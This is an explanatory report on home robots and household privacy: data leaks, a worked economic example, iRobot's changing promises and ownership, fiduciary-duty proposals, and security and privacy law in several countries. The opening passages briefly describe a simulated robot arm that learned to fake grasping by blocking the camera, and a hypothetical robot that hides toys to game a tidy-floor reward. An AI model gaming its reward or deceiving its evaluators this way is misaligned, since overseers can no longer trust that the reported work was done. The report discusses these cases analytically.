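The claim about the robot needs different evidence. Investigators would have to show that the robot could do the task it was given but repeatedly did something else in varied situations, and kept doing it when told to stop. They would also have to rule out an ordinary mistake, an instruction from the company, and a person at the controls.

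No documented case of a home robot meets this standard. Hackers were controlling the Ecovacs vacuums that chased pets. When a control model keeps reaching for the place where a cup used to be, memorised layouts are a better explanation than stubbornness. The nearest example is a simulated robot arm described in OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a post about joint research with DeepMind. The arm learned from people's judgements of its videos. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

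A control model trained by imitation gets no reward for filming more or for avoiding being switched off. Training by trial and error could produce stranger habits. For example, a robot rewarded whenever its camera shows a tidy floor might learn to push toys under the sofa. The lack of reported cases of such behavior is only weak reassurance, since hardly any capable, autonomous robots have worked in homes yet.

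A company could also deliberately train a robot to linger wherever the footage is most useful to the company. The robot would seem to be pursuing a goal of its own, but it would be doing what the company wanted, so the conflict would be between the company and the household over data. An investigator would need to see the training objective as well as the robot's behaviour to tell the difference.

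### A worked example

Suppose that a recording of one cleaning visit is worth $40 to a company as training data. The customer values the privacy they would lose at $25, so they would accept any discount above that. A flatmate values their own lost privacy at $20, but nobody asks the flatmate. If the company offers a $30 discount, it gains $10 (40 − 30), the customer gains $5 (30 − 25) and the flatmate loses $20. The company and the customer both benefit, but the three together lose $5.

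A different discount wouldn't change the total, because it only moves money between the company and the customer. If $V$ is the recording's value to the company, $c$ its cost to the customer and $b$ its cost to the bystander, the two can agree on a price whenever

$$V > c$$

but the three gain overall only if

$$V > c + b$$

With these costs, the company would make any recording worth between $25 and $45 to it, even though the recording would leave the three parties worse off overall. Economists call the flatmate's loss an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the deal. If the company also needed the flatmate's agreement, it would have to pay at least $45 for a recording worth $40, so it wouldn't record.

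Now suppose the company promises to delete the recording after a month but secretly keeps it. This adds $10 to the recording's value, $15 to the customer's cost and $10 to the flatmate's. The customer still accepts $30, believing the cost is $25 when it is really $40.

Later reuse can do similar damage even if the company breaks no promise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company, or whoever buys the company, will use the recording for another purpose. That would be worth $50 to the company but would cost the customer $100 and the flatmate $80. On average, this adds $5 to the company's original figure, $10 to the customer's and $8 to the flatmate's.

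| Version | Company | Customer | Flatmate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording as agreed, $30 discount | +$10 | +$5 | −$20 | −$5 |
| The customer lives alone | +$10 | +$5 | | +$15 |
| Hidden retention | +$20 | −$10 | −$30 | −$20 |
| Possible reuse, which the customer doesn't foresee | +$15 | −$5 | −$28 | −$18 |
| Possible reuse, disclosed, with a $40 discount | +$5 | +$5 | −$28 | −$18 |

Telling the customer that the data may be reused lets them bargain for a bigger discount, but it does nothing for the flatmate, and the total stays the same. Better privacy notices can therefore fix only part of the problem.

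A single discount on the purchase price creates another problem, because the company pays almost nothing for each extra recording after the sale. It therefore has reason to keep a recording worth 50 cents to it even if the household would have paid $5 to prevent it. The training experiments suggest that a company learns much less from a home it has already filmed many times, so much of what a robot records in its second year could be worth less to the company than the household would pay to prevent it.

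These figures are invented, and plausible ones could lead to the opposite conclusion. If the recording also made the robot $10 more useful to other households, and they paid nothing for the improvement, the original deal would have a total gain of $5. Real prices, such as Tau's $30 for a recorded cleaning, show what some customers will accept, but nobody has measured the harm to their flatmates.

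### The case for shared interests

Owners want robots that don't drop plates, and robots learn this partly from recordings made in other people's homes. Someone who opts out of training still benefits from everyone else's recordings, but if everyone opted out, robots might improve much more slowly. This is a reasonable argument for collecting some data from homes, but a weaker one for collecting it from every customer by default, because Physical Intelligence got good results from about 100 homes, and a manufacturer could pay volunteers in that many.

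A reputation for protecting privacy can also be worth money. Some people had bought a Roomba partly because iRobot was good at privacy, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*. But a privacy failure hurts a company's reputation only when people find out about it, which took about two years with iRobot's leaked test images.

Competition has produced at least one concrete improvement. *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DJI introduced Local Data Mode, which keeps a vacuum's data on the robot. Navigation and obstacle avoidance still work in this mode, so DJI, at least, doesn't need its cloud for basic cleaning. The mode came eight months after the Romo's security flaw became public. Nothing published shows that the flaw led DJI to add it, but the publicity probably had some influence. At launch the mode was available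 only on the Romo 2, not on the original Romo, which had the flaw.

Paid consent can also be fair to the customer. If Tau's customers understand the terms and live alone, it is hard to say they have been wronged, even if other people would refuse the same offer.

### How both sides fare against the record

Manufacturers do not always seem to want as much household data as possible. Roborock says it trains obstacle recognition on simulated homes, and Apple stopped keeping Siri recordings by default after the 2019 disclosures. But companies' interests do not seem to match those of households naturally, either. Ecovacs's policy let it keep recordings that owners had deleted, and Amazon removed the Echo setting that kept audio off its servers, although it had a technical reason for doing so.

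Many of the worst incidents don't fit either explanation well. DJI and SharkNinja gained nothing from the flaws in their servers. Still, incentives may have played a part. A company pays the full cost of security engineers but bears only some of the harm from a break-in, so it may hire too few engineers even if it has no interest in anyone's data.

The evidence therefore suggests that manufacturers' and households' interests conflict over particular choices, especially how long to keep recordings, what the default settings are and whether the company can reuse recordings for another purpose. It doesn't show that a company has to act against its customers to make a good home robot.

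### iRobot's promises from 2017 to 2026

A household might use a robot for five years, and the company can keep recordings for longer. iRobot is a useful test of how well privacy promises last, because its chief executive made unusually specific ones in 2017 and the company has since changed owners.

In July 2017, Colin Angle told Reuters that iRobot might reach a deal within a couple of years to share its maps of homes with Amazon, Apple or Google. Reuters first reported that iRobot might sell the maps, but amended the story after a statement from the company, according to MIT Technology Review's *Your Roomba is also gathering data about the layout of your home* (2017). The corrected version, carried by Global News as *Your Roomba may have a map of your home*, said that iRobot would share maps for free and only with customers' consent.

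iRobot stood to gain from free sharing too. Rivals were selling vacuums for under $300, and maps that worked with other smart devices gave people a reason to pay more for a Roomba. Investors liked Angle's plans, and iRobot's shares rose from $35 to $102 in a year. Angle expected most customers to agree to sharing in order to get the smart-home features. "We don't sell your data" was therefore compatible with a business strategy built on the data.

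In September 2017 Angle gave more detailed assurances in IEEE Spectrum's *Interview iRobot CEO Colin Angle on Privacy and Robots in the Home* (2017). iRobot told the magazine in 2022 that his views "remain true". His assurances can be compared with iRobot's November 2024 privacy policy (iRobot, 2024).

| Angle in 2017 | iRobot's policy in 2024 |
|---|---|
| iRobot won't sell customers' data | The same promise, but iRobot may share data with a purchaser in a sale of the company |
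| "None of the images ever leave the robot" (about the Roomba 980) | Owners may choose to send images of obstacles to iRobot |
| The map stays on the robot unless the customer wants to see it | Owners of connected robots may choose not to send map data |
| iRobot won't share data without consent | Outside apps connect only if the owner opts in, but companies under the same owner as iRobot may access data |

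The change on images is fairly mild, since owners have to choose to send them and later Roombas do more with their cameras than the 980 did. The change on maps matters more, because Angle described a map that stayed on the robot until the customer asked for it, while the 2024 wording suggests that a connected robot sends its map unless the owner turns this off. iRobot stores floor plans separately from names and addresses, but by its own definition this "deidentification" is reversible.

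**Amazon's abandoned purchase.** Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion in 2022. The Mozilla Foundation worried that data from people who had chosen a Roomba for its privacy would go to a company that sells goods and targets advertisements. Amazon could have obtained the data without iRobot breaking its promise never to sell it, because Amazon would have owned iRobot.

Amazon's deal to buy iRobot collapsed in January 2024 after European regulators signalled their opposition. According to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*, a summary of iRobot's later bankruptcy, the regulators were concerned that Amazon could shut rivals out of online retail. Competition law kept Amazon from getting households' maps, and a buyer with no online shop might have met less resistance.

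WBUR's *Mass.-based iRobot files for bankruptcy protection; will be taken private under restructuring* reports that Amazon paid iRobot a $94 million termination fee, but iRobot still filed for bankruptcy protection. Angle left as chief executive. iRobot's sales fell by 23% in 2024, and by early 2025 its share of the world market was below 10%. Any advantage it had from its privacy reputation didn't make up for cheaper Chinese competitors, tariffs and debt.

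In November 2025 an affiliate of Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that made most of iRobot's vacuums, bought about $191 million of iRobot's debt. iRobot also owed Picea about $161.5 million for products. On 14 December iRobot filed for bankruptcy with a plan under which Picea would cancel about $254 million of what iRobot owed and take full ownership of the company.

Creditors' interests shape a bankruptcy, and being recorded by a robot gave households no formal role in iRobot's. Only the holders of two groups of claims could vote on the plan, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), and Picea's companies held both groups. Inside Retail's *Judge clears bankrupt IRobot’s sale to Chinese manufacturer* reports that no stakeholder opposed the sale.

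The opposition came from outside the case. Two members of Congress asked for a national security review, also citing data privacy (Bloomberg Law, *Lawmakers Seek Scrutiny of China Ownership in iRobot Bankruptcy*, 2026). On 20 January 2026, the government told the court that such a review was possible and could affect the deal (Bloomberg Government, *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says*, 2026). The takeover closed three days later. The plan required foreign investment approvals, but iRobot's announcement of the closing doesn't mention a review or its result.

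iRobot (2026) set up a US subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect American customers' data and reassure customers and regulators. It has a board of US citizens, its own chief executive and an independent Data Security Officer. ElevenFlo reports that the court papers require iRobot to keep Americans' data in the United States and restrict foreign access to it. The officer must not be affiliated with Picea.

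This is a more serious commitment than an executive's remark in an interview, but it has weak points. Robert McCarthy is a director of both iRobot and iRobot Safe. The court also let iRobot modify the data safeguards and other documents supplementing its bankruptcy plan without returning to court, as long as the changes are consistent with the plan. It isn't clear how much iRobot could loosen the safeguards this way. The court closed the case on 25 February 2026, according to the claims agent Stretto, so no bankruptcy judge is routinely checking the safeguards.

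The bigger limitation is that iRobot Safe is meant only to separate the data from iRobot's foreign owner. Nothing in the announcement limits what iRobot itself collects, how long it keeps the data or whether it trains on it. The arrangement therefore gives some protection to Americans who fear the Chinese government, but little to those who don't want a company to keep pictures of their bedroom. The assurance is vaguer for people outside the United States. TechRadar's *The iRobot takeover is complete* includes Europeans' data in what the safeguards are designed to protect, but the subsidiary's stated responsibility is for US consumers.

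Some of iRobot's founders had been concerned about Chinese ownership, according to Demaitre's (2026) *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*. There is no public evidence that Picea has misused anyone's data or that iRobot ever sold its maps, so the best-known promise of 2017 has held in the narrow sense. But customers who relied on that promise also depended on the company's finances and on who would own it nine years later, and Angle couldn't guarantee either.

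iRobot continues to sell robots with cameras. In July 2026 it launched five Roombas in the United States, including a $1,000 model that uses cameras to avoid obstacles, as Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*, reports. Three weeks later, the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, barred most new foreign-made robot models from the American market, partly because of fears that foreign governments could use them for surveillance. Picea's ownership doesn't by itself settle whether a future Roomba is covered, according to The Gadgeteer's *Why the FCC could make your next robot vacuum harder to buy* (2026). The ban could have an awkward side effect, because if it keeps out new models like the Romo 2, American buyers will have fewer private alternatives to choose from.

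### Calo, Kaminski and Hartzog on household robots

Legal scholars were discussing these problems well before household humanoids went on sale. In *Robots and Privacy* (2012), Ryan Calo argues that robots threaten privacy in three ways. They make direct surveillance easier, and they give companies, governments and hackers access to previously hard-to-reach places, such as the inside of a home. The third threat arises because people respond to robots socially. A robot that seems like a companion can ease its owner's loneliness but also intrude on their solitude, and it may lead them to reveal things they wouldn't enter in a form on a website.

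The leaks from robot vacuums support Calo's point about access. His argument about social responses is harder to test with vacuums and will matter more for humanoids that talk. It also raises a conflict of interest that the worked example leaves out. A company could design a robot's manner to make people less guarded, which would lower the customer's estimate of $c$ without lowering the real cost.

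Margot Kaminski and three colleagues are more optimistic about design. In *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), they divide the harms into data, boundary and social problems. A robot that enters a room while someone is undressing, for example, creates a boundary problem even if it saves nothing. They recommend data minimisation, stated purposes, limits on use, and continuing feedback between robot and user. They also recommend "honest anthropomorphism", meaning that a robot's humanlike features shouldn't mislead people about what it can sense. A robot with eyes on the front of its head and a camera on the back would fail that test.

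They also argue that people will get the benefits of home robots only if they trust the robots. This again suggests that manufacturers and households share an interest, but trust helps honest manufacturers only when customers can tell them from dishonest ones, and a customer can't see who opens a saved video.

Woodrow Hartzog puts more weight on regulation. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), he argues that the FTC is the best US agency to protect consumers from robots that spy on, mislead or manipulate them. One of his concerns is a robot that appears to act by itself while a hidden person controls it. 1X and Tau both disclose their remote operators, so they avoid the clearest form of this deception, though a visitor might not know about the operators. Hartzog's approach works well when a company secretly retains data, because the company has misled someone. It works less well in the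 original example, where the company tells the customer the truth but the flatmate is still worse off.

### Should a robot's maker owe the household loyalty?

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act for another person's benefit. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposes similar duties for online companies that collect personal data, because their users, like a lawyer's clients, depend on them, can't see what they do and are encouraged to trust them. The companies would have to handle data carefully, keep it confidential and not use it against the people it came from, but they could still make money from it.

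Neil Richards and Hartzog go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposing to forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. For a home robot, this could rule out keeping a video for training after the household has deleted it, even if the privacy notice allowed it. Under ordinary consent rules, a company can often make such a practice permissible by adding a sentence to the notice.

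*AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, applies the idea to the AI system itself. They call a system loyal to the extent that it puts its user's interests first and minimises and discloses conflicts of interest. A disloyal household assistant might recommend a detergent because its maker paid for the recommendation. They present loyalty mainly as a design goal and suggest that loyal products could win customers. Both the company's incentives and the robot's behaviour can conflict with the household's interests, and designing a robot to be loyal wouldn't guarantee that its training worked as intended.

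Lina Khan and David Pozen criticise Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Khan later chaired the FTC when it brought the Alexa and Ring cases. Company directors in the United States already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that directors can't faithfully serve both shareholders and users if the company earns its money by exploiting users' data. Unlike doctors, who don't normally earn their income by selling access to patients, Facebook depends on selling access to its users. A duty of loyalty to users would then either be too weak to matter or require a different business model, and Khan and Pozen think lawmakers should pursue that change directly. They also worry that the fiduciary label would make dominant companies look respectable and distract from efforts to reduce their power.

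Balkin replies in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so they would have to respect any duties the law gave companies toward their users, just as they have to obey pollution limits that cost shareholders money. He sees these duties as compatible with competition law. Andrew Tuch adds in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that many corporations, such as asset managers, already owe fiduciary duties to clients while their directors answer to shareholders.

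The replies seem right about directors' duties. Khan and Pozen's point about business models is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to some robot companies than to others. Roborock earns money by selling vacuums, so a duty of loyalty might cost it little. Tau's price depends on the recording, so if loyalty barred it from keeping unblurred video indefinitely, it would have to charge more, change its training methods or stop. Some people would consider that a success, but the customer who wanted a $30 cleaning might not.

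A legal duty would at least outlast Angle's assurances, because it would bind iRobot whoever owned the company. But the duty would not automatically protect everyone in the home. If Tau owed loyalty only to the person who booked the visit, it could still make the deal that costs the flatmate $20.

Extending the duty to everyone the robot records would fix that but create new disputes, because members of a household can want opposite things. In the Taiwanese case, loyalty to the husband would have meant helping him record his wife, while loyalty to the wife would have meant refusing. Trust law offers a partial answer by requiring a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially. A manufacturer could apply this by having the robot stop saving images whenever anyone in the room objects, including someone who didn't pay for the robot.

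## Laws, enforcement and other governance tools

A duty of loyalty to the household is still mostly a proposal. Existing laws cover narrower matters, such as the security of connected devices and what companies may do with personal data. Few of these laws mention robots, and regulators have rarely used them against home robot makers.

### Security rules in Britain and the European Union

Many security rules for household devices go back to Mirai, malware that appeared in 2016. It infected hundreds of thousands of devices and used them to bring down websites including Twitter and Airbnb, as Omdia's *Consumer IoT Device Cybersecurity Standards Policies and Certification Schemes* (2025) recounts. Mirai got in by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, so most rulebooks since then ban shared default passwords.

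EN 303 645, the European standard that the Chinese vacuum makers advertised, begins with that ban. Its 13 groups of provisions also cover vulnerability reports, software updates, encrypted communication and easy deletion of the user's data. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires it. It covers the device and its communication with the company's online services, but not the services themselves. DJI's Romo had a certificate for this standard, which could have been accurate because the flaw was in DJI's server.

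The United Kingdom turned three parts of the standard into law. Since April 2024, its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Office doesn't seem to have announced a fine against a home robot maker. The duties are easy to meet. A company may choose a very short update period as long as it publishes it, and the maker of a vacuum with the Romo's flaw could have met all three duties.

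In the EU, the Radio Equipment Directive has included cybersecurity requirements for internet-connected wireless products since 1 August 2025. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi must have safeguards for the personal data and privacy of "the user and of the subscriber". This wording does not mention other people in the home, such as cleaners or visiting children. Manufacturers can usually assess their own products if they fully apply the matching standard, EN 18031. National market surveillance authorities can order unsafe products off the market.

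The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it doesn't apply yet. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must:

- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings
- protect them against unauthorised access
- process only the data that the product's intended purpose needs
- fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years.

The Act also covers online services that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions, so it applies to servers that EN 303 645 leaves out. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Robots sold before the 2027 date are exempt from these requirements unless the company substantially modifies them later.

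One part of the Act already applies, including to older products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or of a severe security incident. The Ecovacs hijackings would probably have triggered this duty. The Shark flaw exposed far more machines but might not have triggered it, because there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja's 141 days would be much harder to justify under the duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay.

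The Act can require a stricter check for a fixed home security camera than for a robot vacuum that carries a camera into bedrooms. It lists home security cameras and baby monitors as "important" products, whose makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply approved standards. A product's core function decides its category, so a robot sold for cleaning normally falls into the default group, where the manufacturer does its own assessment.

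### European limits on collection and training

Security law mostly does not restrict how a manufacturer uses the data its robot securely collects, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes, must not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes, and must keep it no longer than they require. EU regulators have long treated phrases like "improving users' experience" as too vague to count as a specified purpose.

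The company also needs one of six lawful bases, of which three matter most for home robots. A contract with the owner can justify processing that the robot needs to do its job, such as detecting a sock. It rarely justifies training, because regulators generally don't consider service improvement necessary to perform a contract. For training, the company therefore usually has to rely on the household's consent or on its own "legitimate interests", which it has to balance against the interests of the people it records. Anyone recorded can object to processing based on legitimate interests.

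Consent has to be freely given, and Article 7 makes it suspect if a company won't provide a service unless people consent to processing the service doesn't need. Tau needs live video to steer its robot, but it can clean a kitchen without keeping the video for training. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice said that Facebook users who refuse such unnecessary processing should be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". By that reasoning, Tau would have to offer something like an unrecorded visit at a higher price. Tau could reply that it isn't a dominant platform and that San Francisco has plenty of other cleaners. No court has decided this question for a robot, and Tau doesn't operate in Europe.

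The GDPR also gives some protection to a flatmate, whose loss of privacy the company and the customer could otherwise ignore. Everyone identifiable in a recording has rights over it, and the person who booked the cleaning can't consent for another adult. The company would need that adult's own consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the adult's interests.

The GDPR doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal or household activities, so an owner who checks on the dog through a robot vacuum's camera is usually exempt. The company that provides the camera service still has to follow the GDPR when it stores the video or trains AI models on it. National data protection authorities enforce the rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. None of them seems to have fined a home robot maker over household recordings.

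The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives owners and renters of connected products a right to the data the products generate. An owner could use this right to obtain a robot vacuum's cleaning logs and see how much it had recorded. Manufacturers must build this access into products that went on sale after 12 September 2026, where relevant and technically feasible. A manufacturer also needs a contract with the user before using non-personal data from the product. But the Act is mainly about sharing data, and a guest who neither owns nor rents the robot isn't a "user" and has no rights under it.

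Changes to the GDPR could make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, with safeguards and an unconditional right to object. That right would do little for a guest who doesn't know about the recording. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data for companies that can't reasonably identify the person concerned. This could matter for Ecovacs, which says its vacuums anonymise pictures before uploading them. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before either change takes effect.

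### American consumer, children's and state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives consumers when it breaks its own promises, as the FTC alleged in the Alexa case. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This definition might help a flatmate, who can't easily avoid a robot in their own kitchen, but it is hard to show substantial injury from footage that stays on a company's server. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

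The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can impose fines under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from children under 13. Amended rules, with a main compliance deadline of 22 April 2026, forbid companies to keep children's information indefinitely. They also require separate consent before a company discloses it to third parties for purposes that aren't necessary for the service, and the FTC has said that training AI is such a purpose. COPPA applies only if the service is directed at children or its operator actually knows that it is collecting data from a child, so it would cover a talking robot for six-year-olds but probably not a robot vacuum that happens to film a toddler.

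The FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case over what a robot vacuum's camera recorded. The closest case against a home robot maker involves toys. In September 2025 the US government sued Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robots for children, because its phone app let another company's software collect children's locations. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company couldn't pay.

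State laws vary widely. California's main privacy law lets residents ask a company what it holds about them and have it deleted, and it allows the company to collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for its purposes. The law applies only to businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or half their revenue from selling or sharing data. If all 1,000 households in Tau's pilot booked a $30 visit every week, Tau would earn about $1.56 million a year (1,000 × 52 × $30). Tau, whose terms are among the most sweeping, may therefore be too small for the law to cover.

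Maryland has a stricter rule, which has applied to data processing since 1 April 2026. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service requested by the person the data is about. Many other states let a company collect whatever is necessary for the purposes it discloses, so it can often collect more by disclosing more. Read literally, Maryland's wording could prevent a manufacturer from recording guests for training, since guests haven't requested anything. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and nobody seems to have tested this reading on a robot.

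Laws on particular kinds of data fill some gaps. Illinois, for example, requires written consent for face and voice templates. Wiretap laws restrict the secret recording of conversations, but they generally don't cover silent video. Tau's decision to disable its microphones helps privacy and removes a large legal risk for the company.

### South Korea's response

South Korea has probably applied more governance tools specifically to robot vacuums than anywhere else, though few are binding. In 2023 its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), began a pilot to certify products for "privacy by design", starting with home security cameras. It extended the pilot to vacuums with cameras and to home robots in June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued PIPC standards for personal information protection-oriented design in smart home devices*.

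The certificate covers more than resistance to hackers. *Samsung's flagship robot vacuum upholds high levels of privacy and security* (Shaik, 2024) lists 71 criteria: 14 basic requirements, 28 on whether the processing is lawful, 22 on security and privacy, and 7 on the company's organisation. On 19 December 2024, the PIPC and KISA, the agency that later helped test six vacuums, certified three products: Samsung's Bespoke AI Steam, a system for disguising people in video, and a kiosk for senior centres (The Asia Business Daily, *PbD Certification Awarded for Excellent Personal Data Protection Products*, 2024).

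Four large manufacturers applied for the 2025 round of privacy-by-design certification, which covered domestic robots, robot vacuums, home cameras and in-car recorders. The regulator withheld their names until the results were due that December, according to MLex's *PIPC to assess smart devices for privacy-by-design certification* (2025). This protects companies that fail, but it also prevents shoppers from distinguishing a failed product from one that was never submitted.

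The 2025 security test reported weak firmware settings in a Samsung vacuum with the same name as the certified one. SK Shieldus, which had received the certificate for a home camera system in 2023, reported a data leak in October 2025. A hacker seems to have broken into an employee's personal email and obtained work documents with names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Leak at SK Shieldus*. The leak doesn't show that the camera was unsafe, but a household might read a certificate for one product as an endorsement of the company.

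On 4 March 2025 the PIPC announced an inspection of the vacuum makers Roborock, Ecovacs, Xiaomi, Samsung and LG. The Asia Business Daily's *Ongoing Data Leak Controversy* reports that the PIPC would examine who processes the data, how the companies obtain consent, what they collect and why, where they store and send it, and who else receives it. A hacking test can't answer these questions. The inspection was a preliminary check, which the regulator planned to turn into a formal investigation if it confirmed violations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Repeated Security Controversies of Chinese Companies*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission opened investigation* makes it sound more severe.

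The check was still under way on 23 October 2025, more than seven months later, with the PIPC analysing privacy policies, requesting documents and visiting companies. The PIPC doesn't seem to have published an outcome since, so the inspection isn't evidence that the vacuum makers broke the law or that they followed it.

Critics quoted in the Korean press called the inspection belated and the country's penalties too low. The government fined AliExpress, an online marketplace, 1.978 billion won (about $1.4 million) for giving Koreans' data to some 180,000 overseas sellers, and the affected customers received nothing. The Asia Business Daily contrasts this with the €1.2 billion that Ireland fined Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Korean customers have also had trouble winning compensation because they have had to prove damage themselves. An amendment that a National Assembly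 committee passed in 2025 would shift the burden of proof to companies.

Since 2020, Korean law has required makers and importers of some connected devices to secure those devices. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, traces this duty to Article 45 of the Network Act but describes broad security-by-design obligations as "largely uncodified". The government never issued detailed criteria for what a vacuum maker should do. The National Assembly's research service pointed out this gap in July 2026.

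The government relied on voluntary certification instead. 류 reports that companies obtained about 450 security certificates for connected devices in five years, but only 10 were for home appliances. Officials had no clear legal authority to inspect products on sale, so the 2025 vacuum test, effectively the first check of its kind, went through the Consumer Agency.

The government's argument was that connected devices are too varied for a common standard. The research service replied that this is a reason not to impose one advanced standard on everything, but no reason to leave out basic precautions. The minimum requirements it suggested are the same three as in British law, as 박수형 (2026) reports in *로봇청소기 몰카 위협 증가*. It also wanted:

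- mandatory certification for high-risk devices, such as those in medicine and transport
- a simpler certificate for low-risk devices, based on the manufacturer's own checks
- legal authority to inspect devices, order improvements and recalls, and publish the results.

The last of these would make the most difference to vacuums, because it would have let the agencies order all six companies to correct their firmware settings instead of accepting improvement plans. The proposed risk levels are less promising, because a vacuum might get the simpler certificate on the grounds that a leaked bedroom photo rarely endangers anyone's life. However, the research service wanted inspections to prioritize devices with a large effect on personal information as well as on safety.

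Other reforms are also unfinished. In February 2026, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a plan from the national AI strategy committee, criticised existing security checks as one-off and static. It proposed a system for ethical hackers to report flaws and for companies to fix and disclose them. Two days later, legislators introduced a bill that would let the science minister investigate connected devices and publish the findings. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Information and Communications Network Act to introduce security assessments* lists it as under deliberation. In October, 류's *車부터 AI 가전까지 정보수집 확대…제품 검증·사후관리 '구멍'* (2026) still found no clear security standards or follow-up system for smart appliances, even as the intelligence service tightened rules for devices with cameras at sensitive government sites.

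The PIPC thinks privacy law needs changing too. In its August 2026 consultation notice, it warns that robots, drones and smart glasses raise "privacy issues that cannot be dealt with under the existing legal frameworks". It also acknowledges that people tire of repeated consent requests and understand little of what they accept (PIPC, 2026), even though its own inspection of vacuum makers included checking how they obtain consent. It promised a reform plan by the end of 2026.

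### Orders to delete models

Deleting recordings does not erase what a model has learned from them. Since 2019, regulators have occasionally ordered companies to destroy the model as well.

| Company and year | Data at issue | What the order covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles collected through a deceptive app | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos that people stored in an app | Face recognition models built with them |
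| WW International, 2022 | Children's data from a weight-loss app | Models built with data collected without proper parental consent |
| Ring, 2023 | Customers' videos that staff had reviewed and annotated | Models developed from them, unless deletion is infeasible |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Shoppers' images in a face recognition system | The images and the models derived from them |
| Alipay, 2025 | Kakao Pay customers' data | A model that scored customers' ability to pay |

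All of these orders came from FTC cases except the last, which came from the PIPC. None concerned a home robot. In Europe, the board of national data protection authorities said in Opinion 28/2024 that a regulator could order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data if less drastic measures weren't enough.

Many of these orders cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so they can apply even if only a small share of a model's recordings were unlawful. A robot maker might lose years of work over recordings from a few hundred homes, which gives it a strong reason to keep household recordings separate and track which models used them.

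But the remedy depends on the company's records and honesty. If a company can't trace which models used a video, it may not delete all of them, and the regulator usually has to rely on the company's sworn statement. An order against a robot maker would also have to cover models built on the original and copies already installed in customers' homes. It couldn't reach other people's copies of a publicly released model.

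The Alexa order, by contrast, let Amazon keep models built before the data was deleted. Model deletion is therefore possible but not guaranteed. It also comes too late for someone whose picture is already online, and a household normally can't demand it without persuading a regulator to bring a case.

### Labels, certificates and audits

Japan's security label, JC-STAR, is harmonised with EN 303 645 and American guidance, according to IPA (2026), the agency that runs it. The lower levels rely on the manufacturer's own declaration, while the higher ones require an outside assessment. The US government launched a similar voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The Asia Business Daily's *US 'Cyber Trust Mark' System Officially Implemented* described it in 2025 as in operation, but UL Solutions, the company chosen as lead administrator, withdrew that December.

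UL also sells its own security ratings. When Roborock faced questions about privacy in February 2025, it pointed out that its S9 MaxV Ultra had UL's highest rating, Diamond, according to The Asia Business Daily. The rating may be decent evidence about the robot's defences, and the Korean test later reported no flaw specific to that model. But people were asking about the affiliates and service providers with whom Roborock could share their data, and the rating doesn't answer that question.

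A label is useful if a buyer can tell what it covers. Few buyers will know that EN 303 645 leaves out the server or that a certificate may apply to last year's model. There is also little sign that labels affect sales much. Samsung got its privacy certificate in December 2024, but its share of the Korean market stayed in the high teens in the first half of 2025, according to Asia Economy. A better label for home robots would state a few concrete facts, such as whether pictures leave the robot, whether people look at them and whether the company trains on them by default.

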